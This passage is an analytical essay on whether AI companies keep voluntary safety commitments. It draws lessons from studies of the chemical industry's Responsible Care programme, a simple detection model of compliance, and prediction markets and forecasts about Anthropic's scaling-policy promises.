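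The programme had much in common with AI safety frameworks. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. The association didn't require outside verification and had never expelled a company for falling short, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. The data included 130 companies that belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

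Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. Their statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

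Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Someone who saw only the members' reports might well have concluded that the programme was working. King and Lenox could test this because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They point out that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be very hard in AI, where no comparable database covers weight security or internal use.

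Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Using their main method, which accounted for companies choosing whether to join, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66.

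The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test whether verification helped. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared members with similar non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. But the paper cites other evidence that members polluted more than comparable non-members in the early years, then cut their pollution after certification began.

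Industrial companies may already have had enough reason of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion damages the company's plant and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, verification may do more to make developers reduce risks to outsiders than to make them contain agents that could damage their own systems.

Verification may also need to be backed by penalties. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which twice shared its assessment of a plant with the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", though they warn against generalising from one programme.

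### What survives the uncertainty

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found with two methods that Responsible Care prevented accidents, but one estimate of the effect is more than four times the other. Models of AI companies also predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

The detection condition from the previous section works for other payoffs too. Let *G* be what a company gains from one breach and *L* what it loses in each later round if its rival finds out. With detection probability *d* and discount factor *δ*, the company keeps its promise if

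*G*(1 − *δ*) ≤ *δdL*.

A higher *d* makes this condition easier to satisfy for any positive *G* and *L*. But the chance that a particular company keeps its promise depends on numbers nobody outside it knows. Suppose two analysts agree that *δ* is 0.8 and *L* is 2. One thinks *G* is between 1 and 6, the other thinks it is between 0.5 and 3, and each treats every value in their range as equally likely.

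| Chance that a breach comes out | First analyst's chance of adherence | Second analyst's chance of adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |

They disagree by 40 percentage points in both rows, but both expect better detection to help. A government deciding whether to pay for inspectors could use that conclusion without knowing which of them is right.

Claims about the direction of an effect can still fail when an analyst changes the game. Suppose a new monitoring system raises the chance of an alarm after a breach from 30 to 50 percent, but also raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to 20 percent. Under the previous section's formula for false alarms, the discount factor needed for companies to keep their promises rises from 0.83 to 0.91, so keeping a promise becomes less attractive even though the system detects a larger share of breaches.

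Learning more about a rival can have a similar effect. Suppose a company in the assurance game keeps its promise because it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to do the same. If an inspector is about to reveal what the rival is doing, there is a 40 percent chance that the company will learn of a breach and break its own promise in response, so its chance of keeping that promise falls from 100 to 60 percent. If it had initially thought the rival only 40 percent likely to keep its promise, the inspection would have raised its own chance from zero to 40 percent. This example leaves out the possibility that the prospect of an inspection might make the rival behave better.

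A safer claim is that detection helps when false alarms are rare, and that information about a rival helps when companies are too pessimistic about one another.

### Forecasts that someone could check

There are a few public forecasts about AI companies' commitments. *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...* is a play-money prediction market on whether Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month. The market's probability was 21 percent at one time and 11 percent at another.

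Even the lower figure is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep its word. If traders thought the commitments were 90 percent likely to require a pause, they gave Anthropic about a one-in-eight chance of keeping them, but if they thought the likelihood was only 15 percent, they gave it nearly a three-in-four chance.

The market's creator decided in advance that the answer would be no if Anthropic replaced the commitments with new ones that weren't clearly stronger, because the original ones "did indeed not really matter". But the market was due to close when Anthropic reached ASL-4, or earlier if the judges thought the answer was settled. GovAI points out that Anthropic's policy no longer mentions the ASL-4 standards. This also creates a problem for *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a market about that level alone.

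Forecasters can also disagree widely about the same question. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance that one of the three companies would announce a safety pause on all training runs above some size before 2026. A play-money market on the same question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, gave 12 percent. The two figures may date from different months, but a nearly fivefold difference is a reason not to treat either as a measurement.

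Some predictions are hard to score because they are hard to find. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on thezvi's post asked where he had said so in advance. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit* is easier to check. Its author wrote, while OpenAI's framework was still in beta, that they didn't expect Anthropic to pause until it had sufficient safeguards. But they gave no probability, so we can't tell how confident they were.

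Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones would be a good subject for a better forecast. Before Anthropic trains its next frontier model, an analyst could specify that using it for this research within the 14 days is a breach, that withdrawing the promise after training ends counts as a late revision, and that dated access records would be the deciding evidence. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to see those records. If no outsider sees them, the analyst should record the result as "unknown", not "kept".

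The analyst could then give separate probabilities that Anthropic trains such a model in 2027, that the promise is still in force, and that Anthropic keeps it. With illustrative figures of 90, 80 and 85 percent, the chance that all three happen is 61 percent. If Anthropic withdrew the promise in March, the withdrawal would count against the second estimate but would not test the third.

The last estimate should come from more than one model. If waiting would do Anthropic little harm, self-interest alone should lead it to keep the promise. If a rival is about to release a better model, Anthropic might keep the promise in an assurance game only if it expected the rival to wait too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to fear detection. An analyst might therefore give a range of 60 to 95 percent and explain which payoffs produce each end. That would be more useful than a single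 figure of 80 percent, because readers could see which new evidence should change the estimate.

The analyst could avoid influencing Anthropic by leaving the forecast with a third party and publishing it after the 14 days. But a public warning might make Anthropic more likely to keep its promise, so someone who cares more about whether Anthropic waits than about forecasting accurately might prefer to publish early and risk being wrong.
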